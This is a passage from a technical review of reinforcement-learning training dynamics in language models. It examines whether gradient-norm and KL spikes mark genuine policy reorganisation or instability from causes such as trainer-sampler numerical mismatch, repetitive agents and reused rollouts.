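Liu and colleagues treat large gradient norms as a possible sign of instability. When every attempt at a prompt has failed, their method adds part of the correct solution to the prompt as a hint. In one comparison with GRPO, it raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 39.8% to 44.2%, and its gradient norm was consistently smaller. They conclude that training was smoother, but they did not test this separately from the effect of the hints.

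Longer responses could instead explain those smaller norms. The method's responses became much longer than GRPO's later in training, and its loss averages over the tokens of each response. Averaging over more tokens shrinks the gradient when the individual tokens' gradients partly cancel. The hints may also make the tokens that follow more predictable, which would reduce the gradient further.

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* treats volatile gradients as a cause of collapse. It replaces PPO's loss with one whose gradient shrinks as the policy approaches a target, which gave smoother gradients and better results. Because the whole loss changed, the better results may come from removing the spikes, from aiming at a better target, or from both.

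Li and colleagues' method illustrates why the gradient norm is a poor measure of quality across algorithms. The method traces which commands affected the files that the grader checks, then shifts the advantage towards the steps containing those commands while keeping the average weight per token at one. If half the tokens get double weight, the other half get none, and the tokens' gradients point in unrelated directions, the norm rises by 41% on the same responses, before the policy has learned anything from the change.

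Yang and colleagues came closest to directly testing where large gradients come from. While training Qwen2.5-7B on logic puzzles, they applied updates from only the tokens with a probability below 25%, which reproduced most of the pattern of a full update. The probabilities of tokens above 75% even changed more when the update left those tokens out than when it used them alone. In full updates, slightly fewer than half of the likely tokens with a positive advantage moved in the intended direction.

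They then reduced the influence of unlikely tokens, or updated them separately from the rest. In a three-billion-parameter model, the first change improved puzzle performance over ordinary GRPO by 35.9%, the second by 38.5%, and both together by 46.2%. The tokens with the largest gradients had been interfering with the others, so a large gradient norm can accompany less effective learning. The experiment did not cover reward jumps, so we cannot tell from it what a spike at a particular jump means.

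## Spikes caused by unstable training

The policy can change quickly when reward falls sharply as well as when it rises, so gradient norm and KL can spike in both cases. A spike can therefore be evidence that the model has found a new solution only if it differs from the spikes in a failing run. The most closely studied failure begins when the program that generates rollouts and the program that trains on them assign slightly different probabilities to the same tokens.

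### How a small numerical difference can grow

Computers keep a limited number of digits for each value, so the order in which they add values can change the total. In an extreme example from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Rollout and training software add in different orders, and the order in rollout software can depend on how many requests it is handling at once.

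The company asked a large Qwen model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company used software that kept the order of operations fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical.

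The trainer and the sampler assign almost the same probability to most tokens but very different probabilities to a few. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports log-probability gaps near 1.0, which means the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 2.7. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a report on a multimodal model, describes tokens that the sampler gave a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave a probability as low as 0.01.

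If GRPO's ratio takes the current probability from the trainer and the old one from the sampler, a token whose probability is 40 times lower in the trainer starts with a ratio of 0.025, as though training had already caused that drop. Small gaps also matter if they have the same sign. A log-probability gap of 0.001 per token changes the probability of a 1,000-token response by a factor of 2.7.

The mismatch also affects the gradient, because a token's gradient is larger when the trainer gives it a low probability. In this example, the gradient is 1.65 times as large at 1% as at 40%, and the token appears about 40 times as often as the trainer's probability implies. Batches therefore contain more unlikely tokens, with large gradients, than they should.

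If those gradients make the policy worse, the cycle can repeat on a larger scale. The worse policy may produce more unlikely tokens, on which the two programs differ most, or longer responses, in which more error can accumulate. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, prove that the gradient error is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises that limit ninefold.

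They also provide evidence that the mismatch depends on training rather than being constant noise. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, the mismatch rose and validation accuracy collapsed near update 300, while the gradient norm climbed. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth kept the mismatch down. Larger updates must therefore contribute to the mismatch in some way, though this doesn't confirm every step of the cycle.

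The earliest sign in these runs was a surge in response length around update 100, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. It appeared in both the 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one. Training stayed stable when Zhang and colleagues responded to the surge by repeatedly halving the learning rate, starting at update 204 in the smaller model and update 160 in the larger.

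Another remedy is importance weighting, which multiplies each contribution to the gradient by the trainer's probability divided by the sampler's. Li and Liu (2025) show that exact weights for whole responses are impractical because their variance can grow like $(1+\chi^2)^T$, where $T$ is the response length in tokens and $\chi^2$ measures how much the trainer and sampler disagree per token. If $\chi^2$ is 0.001, this factor is 2.7 for 1,000 tokens and about 3,000 for 8,000.

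Trainers therefore often cap the weights or discard the most extreme cases, which strongly affects the gradient norm. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which used three random seeds, methods that limited each token's weight kept the peak norm below 4. With exact weights, the norm reached 70 and reward was lower. The smallest norm came from a method that discarded 95% of responses, so a low norm can also mean that most of the batch was thrown away.

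### Collapses with and without the mismatch

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Speed Kills Stability*, investigated unstable training after four of their own runs failed. They were using GRPO to train Qwen3-14B-Base to solve problems with software tools over several turns, with 1,024 rollouts per batch. After a period of stable learning, the gradient norm suddenly exploded and the model collapsed, and the usual remedies did not help. Runs that took one gradient step per batch failed as well as runs that took four, so reusing rollouts could not fully explain the collapse.

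The post places the gradient norm's explosion before the collapse but does not give the time between them. A later revision corrects several readings of the post's figures, which is another reason not to rely on the exact order. Because all four runs failed, they cannot show how often a gradient norm explodes harmlessly.

A test of whether the mismatch causes collapse must vary only the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* does this with VeXact, rollout software whose probabilities exactly match the trainer's. The researchers trained the same models with VeXact and with vLLM, a widely used rollout program. They began with REINFORCE, using each batch for a single update. With vLLM, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model improved until about update 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact,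 the model kept improving and its reward reached 0.753. In the failing runs of this model and a 1.7-billion-parameter one, reward and gradient norm became unstable at the same time.

Under GRPO, the smaller model held a reward of about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the result depended on which program supplied the old probabilities for GRPO's ratio. When the trainer recalculated them, reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 updates, partly recovered, and then dropped to almost zero after update 1,665. The gradient norm spiked only after the first decline had begun. When the trainer used the sampler's stored probabilities, reward sank to about 0.4 without a comparable spike in the loss.

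KL computed from the ratio rose in the second case, but in the first case it stayed almost flat for the first 700 updates. When the trainer recalculates the old probabilities, it computes both halves of the ratio. The curve therefore shows per-update KL but not trainer-sampler KL, even though the mismatch is already biasing the updates.

The partial recovery shows that reward can climb even during a failing run. Someone who saw the chart only after update 650 would see just the rise from a low level. The detailed timing comes from the main runs, but VeXact was also more stable with two more random seeds, another set of mathematics problems and a Llama model.

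Thinking Machines compared three runs on mathematics problems. Without any correction, reward collapsed, and both the loss and the trainer-sampler KL spiked around update 318, at about the time of the collapse. With importance weighting, the KL stayed around 0.001 with occasional spikes, and training went smoothly. When the trainer and sampler agreed exactly, the KL was zero throughout and training was also smooth. Only one run links the timing of a spike to a collapse, but the importance-weighted run shows that trainer-sampler KL can spike without harming training.

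### Are rounding errors large enough to do this?

Rounding errors seem too small to cause a collapse on this scale, and they should point in random directions and so cancel out over a batch. A batch of 768 responses with 1,000 tokens each contains 768,000 errors, and if they were independent with a mean of zero, averaging would shrink them nearly 900-fold. The three runs in the chart could also be unrepresentative.

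However, the errors are partly systematic. Hugging Face's *defeating the trainer generator precision mismatch in trl* measured them while training a small model to write shorter responses. The rounding gap had a nonzero average, and its correlation with the advantage grew from 0.002 to 0.069 within 50 updates. The gap was also about 50 times larger on rare tokens than on common ones.

By update 50, rounding had shifted the ratio by more than 10% for about a quarter of tokens, and ratio clipping made the distortion worse. The cosine similarity between the actual gradient and an undistorted one, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell from 0.99 to about 0.55.

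Removing the rounding gap from the ratio restored learning even though the trainer still computed gradients at the mismatched precision, so the distorted ratio caused this failure. But the failed run stalled from the start and never collapsed, so the result only partly answers the objection. The gap was also unusually large because the trainer and sampler used different number formats. Raising the learning rate tenfold, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' remedy, restored learning too, presumably because real changes in the policy then became larger than the rounding gap.

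The VeXact comparison is better evidence that the effect isn't a lucky pick, because it held over three seeds. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* also reports lower reward over 100 updates with mismatched software than with exact agreement. The effect is real, but training can still be smooth despite a mismatch, as it was with importance weighting.

### Agents that repeat themselves

Collapse can also begin with repetitive behaviour. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to act in small games, most of them over several turns. In a gambling task, the models weighed the options in varied ways early in training but later repeated the same phrases. The researchers call this an "Echo Trap", in which training keeps reinforcing a pattern that earned reward until the rollouts hardly differ and the models can learn little from them.

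In two of three games, the spread of rewards narrowed before reward fell or the gradient norm spiked. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses slippery ice, the spread dropped at update 40, and reward collapsed at update 90 as the gradient norm spiked. In the gambling task, the spread reached its lowest point around update 70, reward peaked at update 120, and the gradient norm spiked at update 170. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, spread and reward fell together near update 10, and the spike came 100 updates later. These intervals are approximate because the paper gives the spike times by game without saying which training algorithm they belong to. The models in all three games had half a billion parameters.

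Wang and colleagues then trained only on the prompts with the widest spread of rewards. In FrozenLake with PPO, dropping the quarter of prompts with the narrowest spread delayed the collapse from update 100 to update 140, and dropping half prevented it. This supports a causal link between narrow spread and collapse. But the spread in FrozenLake narrowed while performance was near its best, and it will narrow in any policy that masters its task.

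### Reused rollouts and the output layer

Taking many gradient steps on each batch saves some of the compute needed to generate rollouts. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When to Stop Reusing* that this sped up learning at first and later ruined it. Over these steps, a token that was very unlikely at sampling can become many times more likely, which gives it a huge ratio of new to old probability. Ratio clipping does not limit the resulting update if the token's response has a negative advantage, because GRPO then keeps the unclipped term at high ratios. A ratio of 30 therefore makes the push against the token 30 times as strong as a ratio of 1 would.

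The effect is concentrated in the output layer, the last matrix in the model, which turns its internal state into a score for every possible token. One token contributes the gradient

$$G_i=\rho_i\hat A_i\,(e_i-\pi_i)\,h_i^\top$$

where $\rho_i$ is the ratio, $\hat A_i$ the advantage, $h_i$ the internal state and $\pi_i$ the list of probabilities for all tokens. The vector $e_i$ has a 1 for the sampled token and zeros elsewhere. Earlier layers receive this error signal only after it has passed back through the rest of the network, which usually weakens it.

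Across six models and four kinds of task, the weights of the output layer began to change sharply as performance fell, while the other layers stayed stable. Miao and colleagues compared several warning signals in one of these settings, Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. The output layer's gradient norm spiked at the onset of collapse, but the total gradient norm, the clip fraction and the KL from the sampling policy showed no clear spike. A spike in one layer may not show up in the total gradient norm because the total also includes roughly 200 other matrices.

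A large output-layer norm can prove that the policy has moved far from the one that produced the batch. Let $\hat\chi^2$ measure that movement, and let $c_{\max}$ be the largest squared gradient that any one token in the batch would have at a ratio of 1. Then

$$\hat\chi^2\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert G\rVert^2}{c_{\max}}-1$$

where $G$ is the average over all tokens. As long as $\lVert G\rVert^2$ is below $c_{\max}$, the right-hand side is negative and the bound gives no information. After a quiet plateau, the norm can therefore rise a long way without implying a dangerous shift.

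Miao and colleagues also used the signal to control training. Whenever the change in the squared norm exceeded the average change by a set threshold, their method discarded the gradient and generated new rollouts. This avoided the collapses and reached the same performance as ordinary training with half to two thirds fewer rollouts. But the threshold was low, at 0.1 to 1 standard deviations. If the changes followed a bell curve, a threshold of 0.5 would flag 31% of steps, so the method's success does not show that most flagged rises would have led to a collapse.

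### Steps that are too large, and extremes that averages hide

A step can point in the right direction and still do harm if it is too long. For a step of length $\eta$, the analysis by Suk and Duan gives an approximate change in the log-odds of success of

$$\Delta\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\ \approx\ \eta\,\Delta\mu+c\,\eta^2\,(V^+-V^-)$$

Here $\Delta\mu$ measures how strongly the step favours successful responses over failed ones, and $c$ is a positive constant. $V^+$ measures how unevenly the step affects different successful responses, and $V^-$ measures the same for failed ones. There are usually many more ways to fail than to succeed, so $V^-$ tends to be larger than $V^+$, which makes the second term negative. The second term outweighs the first once $\eta$ exceeds $\Delta\mu/[c(V^--V^+)]$.

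Suk and Duan construct cases in which every step points in a favourable direction and the success rate still falls to zero. Their proofs apply to these chosen examples and do not establish when spikes occur. In their three runs with a language model, they tested how accuracy depends on the accumulated progress of the updates, but not whether spikes precede a collapse.

The theory suggests that a fixed learning rate is most likely to be too high near the end of a jump. For a given response length and $\Delta\mu$, the step that guarantees progress shrinks in proportion to $1-p$, while GRPO's actual step varies with $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The ratio of the actual step to the safe one grows as $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is 0.03 when the success rate $p$ is 0.1%, 1 at 50% and 10 at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest this as one reason success rates can stall below 100%. This is a guess, but it might also help explain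 the DELTA run that collapsed after the policy had mastered its puzzles.

Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains how stable averages can hide extreme updates in models that use tools. The text that follows a tool call is often unlikely under the reference policy, so ratios with the reference's probability in the denominator can become very large. If one token in 10,000 has a ratio of 100 and the rest have a ratio of 1, the mean squared ratio, which governs the noise in the gradient, doubles, but the average size of the log-ratio is only 0.0005.

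In a small experiment, the 95th percentile of the absolute log-ratio rose steadily after tool calls but not in ordinary text. Restricting the tools' output suppressed this rise. Average loss, reward and entropy showed no matching spike, so the warning appeared while reward was still stable. However, the published charts do not show a later collapse, and Microsoft does not report the number of runs.

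### Can a spike be interpreted when it first appears?

| Failure | Gradient norm compared with the fall in reward | Other signals | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with tool use (Liu, Li and colleagues) | Described as before, interval not given | None timed | Four failed runs |
| Mismatch under REINFORCE (VeXact comparison) | Together | Loss also abnormal | Two models |
| Mismatch under GRPO, recalculated probabilities (VeXact comparison) | After the first decline | KL flat for 700 updates | Timing from one main run; stability result repeated |
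| Mismatch without correction (Thinking Machines) | Not reported | Trainer-sampler KL together with the fall | One collapse |
| Mismatch with growing responses (Zhang and colleagues) | Climbs around the collapse | Length surges about 200 updates before | Timing from one model; length surge in two |
| Repetitive agents (Wang and colleagues) | Together or after | Reward spread narrows first in two games | Three games |
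| Reused rollouts (Miao and colleagues) | No clear spike in the total; output layer together | KL shows no clear spike | One setting for these signals |
| Extreme ratios after tool calls (Microsoft) | Not reported | Extremes grow while reward is stable | Small experiment, no later collapse shown |

The total gradient norm is a poor early warning of collapse. In most of the runs with usable timing, it spiked when reward was already falling, or later. The height of the spike does not help much either, since changing only the correction method could move the peak from below 4 to 70.

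The spread of rewards within groups is more useful. It widens when a policy starts to solve a task it had almost always failed, and in two of the agent games it narrowed before the collapse. A spike with a widening spread therefore looks more like an improvement, at least on a task where the success rate began near zero. But a policy that succeeds about half the time already has a wide spread, and a mismatch could still ruin that policy.

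Trainer-sampler KL can also help identify the cause, since a real gain need not change it. If it stays flat while gradient norm and per-update KL spike, numerical mismatch is less likely to be the cause. If it spikes too, training may be unstable, but the spike isn't conclusive because Thinking Machines has seen harmless ones.

A surge in response length is a less reliable way to tell the two cases apart. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, it came about 200 updates before the collapse, but the small transformers that suddenly learned to count symbols also began to write much longer responses as their accuracy jumped.

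None of these studies tested its warning signs on a reward jump after a long plateau, so the rate of false alarms for such jumps is unknown. On this evidence, gradient norm and per-update KL alone cannot distinguish a gain from the start of a collapse when a spike first appears. Reward spread, trainer-sampler KL and the direction of reward over the next updates can make one explanation more likely. However, even a sustained rise in reward may not last, as the partial recovery in the vLLM run shows.

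## Whether the policy is reorganised at a jump

A policy can be reorganised in three senses. Its outputs may change, for example if it works through a problem that it used to guess at. It may compute its outputs differently, or its weights may have moved a long way. A real jump requires different outputs, since the policy cannot otherwise score higher on the same tasks with the same grader. It does not require a new internal computation or a large change in the weights, so even a real and lasting gain does not show that the policy was reorganised in either of those senses.

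### Outputs, internal computation and weights

KL divergence compares the probabilities that two policies give to the same outputs, so it can't detect a change in internal computation that leaves those probabilities the same. For example, one network might recall that 7 × 8 is 56, while another adds up eight sevens internally. If both give every possible answer the same probability, the KL divergence between them on that question is zero.

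Weights can also change without affecting the outputs. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, rotated and reordered parts of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base so that many individual weights changed but the model still computed the same function. KL cannot detect such a change. The paper does derive a condition under which a small per-update KL limits how far the weights move:

$$\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}$$

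Here $K$ is the per-update KL, and $\mu$ is the lowest sensitivity of the outputs to the weights in any direction the update might take. With a KL of 0.0001 nats, the weights can move by at most about 0.014 if $\mu$ is 1, but by up to 14 if $\mu$ is one in a million. Large networks have many directions in which moving the weights hardly changes the outputs, so a KL curve that stays low is weak evidence that the weights moved little.

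KL can also understate important changes in the outputs. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis*, distinguish between writing an attempt at a problem and deciding whether to stop or try again. An attempt takes hundreds of tokens, while they treat the decision as a single choice, so KL mostly reflects the writing. If training raises the chance that a policy rechecks a wrong answer from 5% to 95%, that adds about 2.65 nats to the KL, or less than 0.003 nats per token in a 1,000-token response. In the paper's arithmetic experiments, reinforcement learning generalised better than supervised training mainly because it improved these decisions.

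Gradient norm does not directly measure any of the three changes, because it is the size of the gradient before the optimiser takes a step. It can spike when there is nothing to reorganise, as it did in the one-number policy. The weights can also change a lot while the norm stays low, if many small steps go in the same direction.

### A gridworld policy that changes in stages

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy's complexity jumps along with its reward by training a simulated mouse to find cheese. The mouse moves one cell at a time through an open 11-by-11 grid and earns less reward the longer it takes. The cheese is in a random cell in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. The policy is a convolutional network trained from scratch with REINFORCE.

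There are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, so the regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) could be calculated exactly. Sampling noise therefore cannot have caused any jump in the curve.

With $\alpha=0.6$, 23 of 25 runs passed through three policies:

1. The mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner and picks up the cheese if a shortest route to the corner passes through it.
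3. It takes a shortest route to the cheese, wherever that is.

Regret stayed almost constant under each policy and fell sharply between policies. The mouse's behaviour therefore changed qualitatively, from ignoring the cheese to using its position in some cases and then in all cases.

To look beyond behaviour, Elliott and colleagues used the local learning coefficient, which measures how precisely the weights must be set for the policy to perform as it does. If each setting of the weights is a location in a landscape and the height is the regret, a trained policy sits at the bottom of a valley. The coefficient is low when the valley is roomy, meaning that many weights can change without harming performance, and it is higher when the valley is tighter.

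More exactly, let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the policy's own. For small $\varepsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient. If regret grows as $w_1^2$, only one weight matters and $\lambda$ is ½. If it grows as $w_1^2+w_2^2$, two weights matter and $\lambda$ is 1. A weight with no effect on regret adds nothing.

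Nobody can measure that volume directly in a large network. The researchers instead added random noise to the weights, while pulling them back towards their starting point and towards low regret, and measured the average rise in regret. In these experiments, the estimated coefficient is that rise multiplied by 1,000. It averaged 28 for the first policy, 126 for the second and 329 for the third. At each transition the coefficient rose quickly as the regret fell, a pattern the paper calls "opposing staircases".

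The paper's theory explains why a learner might change in steps. It describes an idealised learner that prefers the policy with the lowest value of

$$F=nG+\lambda\log n$$

where $n$ is the number of episodes seen so far and $G$ is the regret. A simple policy with higher regret can win while $n$ is small, but a more complex and more successful one wins eventually. If the second policy has a coefficient 98 higher and a regret 0.1 lower, the switch comes after about 8,900 episodes. The preference depends exponentially on the difference in $F$, so it can reverse quickly even though the evidence builds up gradually.

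The theory describes a learner that updates a probability distribution over all possible weights, and it is still unclear how closely gradient descent resembles this learner. Plateaus alone do not favour the theory, because Schaul and colleagues showed that tasks competing for shared weights can also produce them. The coefficient did rise at each transition, which is a more distinctive prediction of the theory.

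One possible objection is that a good policy simply has more reward to lose when noise disturbs its weights. Elliott and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the coefficient was just a linear function of regret ($p\approx0.0001$), although a curved relationship is still possible. Late in training, the coefficient gradually fell while the policy and its regret barely changed, which is better evidence against the objection. The network was apparently settling into a simpler way of producing the same behaviour.

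They also estimated the coefficient using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the second and third policies are equally good. It still often spiked or changed slope when one policy replaced the other, although these estimates were much noisier. So a change in the network can be detectable even where behaviour looks the same. The length of the weight vector rose smoothly from about 70 to 77, which makes a sudden growth in the weights unlikely, but the vector could have changed direction quickly without changing much in length.

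The number of stages depended on the task settings. The discount rate $\gamma$ determines how much reward the mouse loses by taking longer. At $\gamma=0.99$, where delay reduces reward only slightly, and with $\alpha$ at 0.6 or 0.7, the policy always went straight from moving up or left to seeking the cheese. At $\gamma=0.98$ and $\alpha=0.7$, only some runs skipped the corner-seeking stage. When the cheese was always in the corner during training, the policy learned to seek the corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. The same final policy can thus be reached in one jump or two, so a single jump in reward need not mean that the policy learned only one thing.

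It is uncertain how far this applies to language models. The gridworld network learned from scratch, while a pretrained language model may already use the successful strategy occasionally. Repeating the measurement on a language model would also require a great deal of sampling. Each estimate used 144 million episodes (five sampling runs of 6,000 steps, with 4,800 episodes per step), whereas the 450-update plateau on the HAS puzzles contained fewer than 350,000 attempts. Elliott and colleagues plot the coefficient, regret and weight length over training, but not gradient norm or KL, so even this experiment does not test whether spikes mark the transitions.

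### How RLVR changes a language model's weights

RLVR appears to leave more of a language model's weights unchanged than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. When Zhu and colleagues compared models before and after training, 36–92% of the stored weights were unchanged after RLVR, compared with 0.6–19% after supervised fine-tuning. Some of this difference comes from rounding. Models often store weights in a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart, so smaller changes can disappear. With a higher learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity in the weight changes vanished.

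The location of the changes is more informative. A weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with its own strength, and the strongest few are its main directions. RLVR hardly rotated these directions or altered their strengths, and it changed the weights most important to them less often than chance would predict. When Zhu and colleagues rotated and reordered layers without changing what the model computed, the updates in those layers no longer occurred in their usual places, so the layout of the pretrained weights must help determine where training changes them.

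The researchers also trained some weights while freezing the others. Training only the weights that were small or lay outside the main directions, about 70% of the total, closely reproduced the KL curve and final accuracy of full training. Training only the half of the weights most important to the main directions made KL rise slowly and gave the worst results. A rising KL curve therefore doesn't imply that the main directions have changed.

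Most of these comparisons cover a whole training run. In one run with checkpoints at 240, 720 and 1,200 updates, the same regions of the weight matrices kept changing throughout. That study did not look at a reward jump. If a jump occurred in such a run, it probably did not change the main directions much, unless later training reversed the change. But small changes to the weights can have a large effect on the outputs.

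In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that a single direction in each weight matrix's update captures nearly all of the improvement. For each matrix, they subtracted the starting weights from the trained ones, kept only the strongest direction in the difference, and scaled it up to the size of the full update. Adding these scaled updates to the starting model recovered about 99% of the trained model's performance on average.

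This result involves one direction for each weight matrix, not one for the entire model. The paper also describes recovering over 99% of the gains, but its measure is the reconstructed model's accuracy divided by the trained model's. If training raised accuracy from 60% to 80%, a ratio of 99% would mean the reconstructed model reached 79.2%, which would still recover 96% of the gain.

The dominant direction also changed smoothly from checkpoint to checkpoint. A linear fit between this direction and accuracy explained 91% of the variation on average. A good fit is easy to get with thousands of coordinates and far fewer checkpoints, so better evidence comes from the paper's forecasts of the later state of the update, which used early checkpoints and had an average error below 5%.

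Reward can jump even when the weights move smoothly. In the one-number policy, when $\theta$ moves at a constant speed, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at first and then steep. Cai and colleagues did not test whether their forecasts would work across a long plateau, where the early checkpoints might contain little except noise.

### How RLVR changes a language model's internal activity

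Internal activity has also changed gradually where researchers have tracked it through RLVR. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activity into many features, some of which people can interpret. They trained one autoencoder on the starting model and 13 checkpoints from a GRPO run on mathematics, so they could follow the same features through training. They measured activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, so differences between answers could not explain the results.

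The changes were small and smooth, and the largest occurred near the output. The features that grew stronger mostly marked layout, such as breaks between steps and the symbols around formulas. About 86% of this growth came in the first 50 updates, while reasoning improved more slowly.

Artificially strengthening these features in the starting model raised its accuracy from 5.0% to 19.2% when answers had to be in the required format, compared with 17.5% for the trained model. The intervention changed accuracy only modestly when the grader ignored format. An early rise in reward can therefore come largely from better formatting, with little change in how the policy solves problems.

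*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) describes an internal reorganisation in a model that learned tic-tac-toe. Activity in a middle layer separated board positions mainly by whose turn it was before training, and mainly by how far the game had progressed afterwards. A statistic for separation by turn fell from 5,285 to 316, while the one for progress rose from 274 to 2,330. Both kinds of information were present throughout. Separation by strategic situation, such as the need to block an opponent, stayed weak.

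The checkpoints were 300 updates apart, too far to show whether the change was sudden. The statistics also come from one axis of a t-SNE plot, which shows complex data in two dimensions and can distort distances. Internal measurements also may not reflect the policy, because a network can contain information that its policy does not use. In this study, a simple classifier could perfectly distinguish possible boards from impossible ones by reading the model's activity, but the model produced ordinary moves for both.

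*How LLMs Learn to Reason* (Hu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that RLVR first creates separate "skill islands" and later joins them into a web. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model whose reward rose quickly and then slowly, and whose correct answers grew shorter and then longer. A simple network model in which the islands and the web were visible produced similar curves, but this does not prove that the language model contains the same structure. Even in the simple model, the possible connections were fixed from the start, and the diagrams show only those with a probability above 95%, so connections that strengthen gradually can seem to appear suddenly when they cross that threshold.

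The paper's learning curves for individual problems are more relevant. Performance on some problems improved abruptly in both the simple model and the language model, even though average reward rose smoothly. But the curves don't show whether the language model's internal computation changed at the same moments.

### A sudden rise in entropy without a gain in accuracy

Outputs can also change suddenly while the success rate stays the same. In *Internalize the Temperature*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took models whose entropy had fallen so low during reinforcement learning that progress had slowed. They then used self-distillation, with no reward, to train each model to imitate a slightly more random version of itself, made by dividing its logits by 1.2. Entropy rose slowly at first and then jumped around the ninth or tenth update, while accuracy on two benchmarks stayed within its normal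 variation.

At the jump, sampled responses began to depart from the model's most likely response at about token 50 instead of token 57. The paper's explanation is that some unlikely continuations became common enough to be sampled, and each one changed the context for every later token. A small change in probabilities could therefore produce a much larger change in the text.

When the training was repeated with the two policies in the KL loss swapped, entropy rose by a similar amount and jumped at about the same time, although the gradient norm was consistently lower. The gradient norm therefore did not determine how much the outputs changed.

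Internal activity was almost identical before and after self-distillation, with a similarity score above 0.999 in every layer. This score comes from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but the accuracy results come from one with 8 billion. Both versions of the smaller model were also given the same text, so the score excludes differences that arise when the new policy writes different text. Even with these limits, the experiment suggests that outputs can shift abruptly with very little internal change.

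### Strategies and concepts in game-playing agents

Research on games had already found distinct stages of learning. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, in which two teams learned by playing against each other. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million episodes later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and roughly 10 million episodes after that, the hiders learned to keep the ramps away from the seekers.

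These were clear changes in behaviour, but they came partly from changes in the task, because each new strategy made the game harder for the other team. Reward was a poor guide to progress because one team's gain was the other's loss, so the researchers also tracked behaviour such as how far the agents moved objects.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used simple classifiers and regressions to look for human chess concepts in the network's activity at successive points in training. Many concepts became much easier to detect during a fairly short period early on. Elliott and colleagues cite this work as earlier evidence that reinforcement learning can proceed in stages. But AlphaZero learned by imitating the results of its own search, not by GRPO or REINFORCE, so its training signals are hard to compare with those in RLVR. The findings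 also show when information became available inside the network, which is not necessarily when the policy began to use it.

### What would show a reorganisation at the jump

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) tracks a model's accuracy on a task during pretraining and compares activity in its middle layers between every pair of checkpoints. The same method could reveal a reorganisation at a reward jump. Checkpoints before the jump would resemble one another, as would those after it, but the two groups would differ. The checkpoints would need to be only a few updates apart, because the jump may last only a few dozen updates.

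Researchers should run every checkpoint on the same text, since internal activity will differ if one policy writes a guess and another writes fifty steps of working. The internal change at the jump should also exceed the change over other stretches of the run with a similar KL between their first and last checkpoints. Otherwise, it may only reflect how much the outputs changed. Finally, researchers would need to disable whatever had changed inside the network and see whether success fell, or transfer it to an earlier checkpoint and see whether success rose. Without such a test, the internal change could be a side effect.

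| Study | What it followed | Timing of the change | Gradient norm and KL alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott and colleagues | Behaviour and local learning coefficient | Abrupt, at the reward jumps | Neither |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Mostly before and after training | KL in some runs |
| Cai and colleagues | Main direction of the weight update | Smooth across checkpoints | Neither |
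| Du and colleagues | Internal features | Smooth, mostly in the first 50 updates | Neither |
| Nagar and Tan | Prominence of concepts in a middle layer | Checkpoints too far apart to tell | Neither |
| *Internalize the Temperature* | Entropy, with internal activity before and after | Abrupt for entropy, with no gain in accuracy | Gradient norm; KL before and after |

None of these studies tracked internal computation, gradient norm and KL together through a reward jump. The gridworld study comes closest, because the learning coefficient rose at the same time as the reward, but it includes no curves for gradient norm or KL. The claim that spikes in these two signals reveal a reorganised policy is therefore still untested.

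## Abrupt gains in other kinds of training, and the effect of scoring

Researchers have studied networks during sudden gains more closely in supervised training than in reinforcement learning. In those experiments, the networks sometimes began changing internally long before the gain was visible. Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as language models grow, and researchers disagree about how much of the jump comes from the way they score it.

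### Grokking on arithmetic tables

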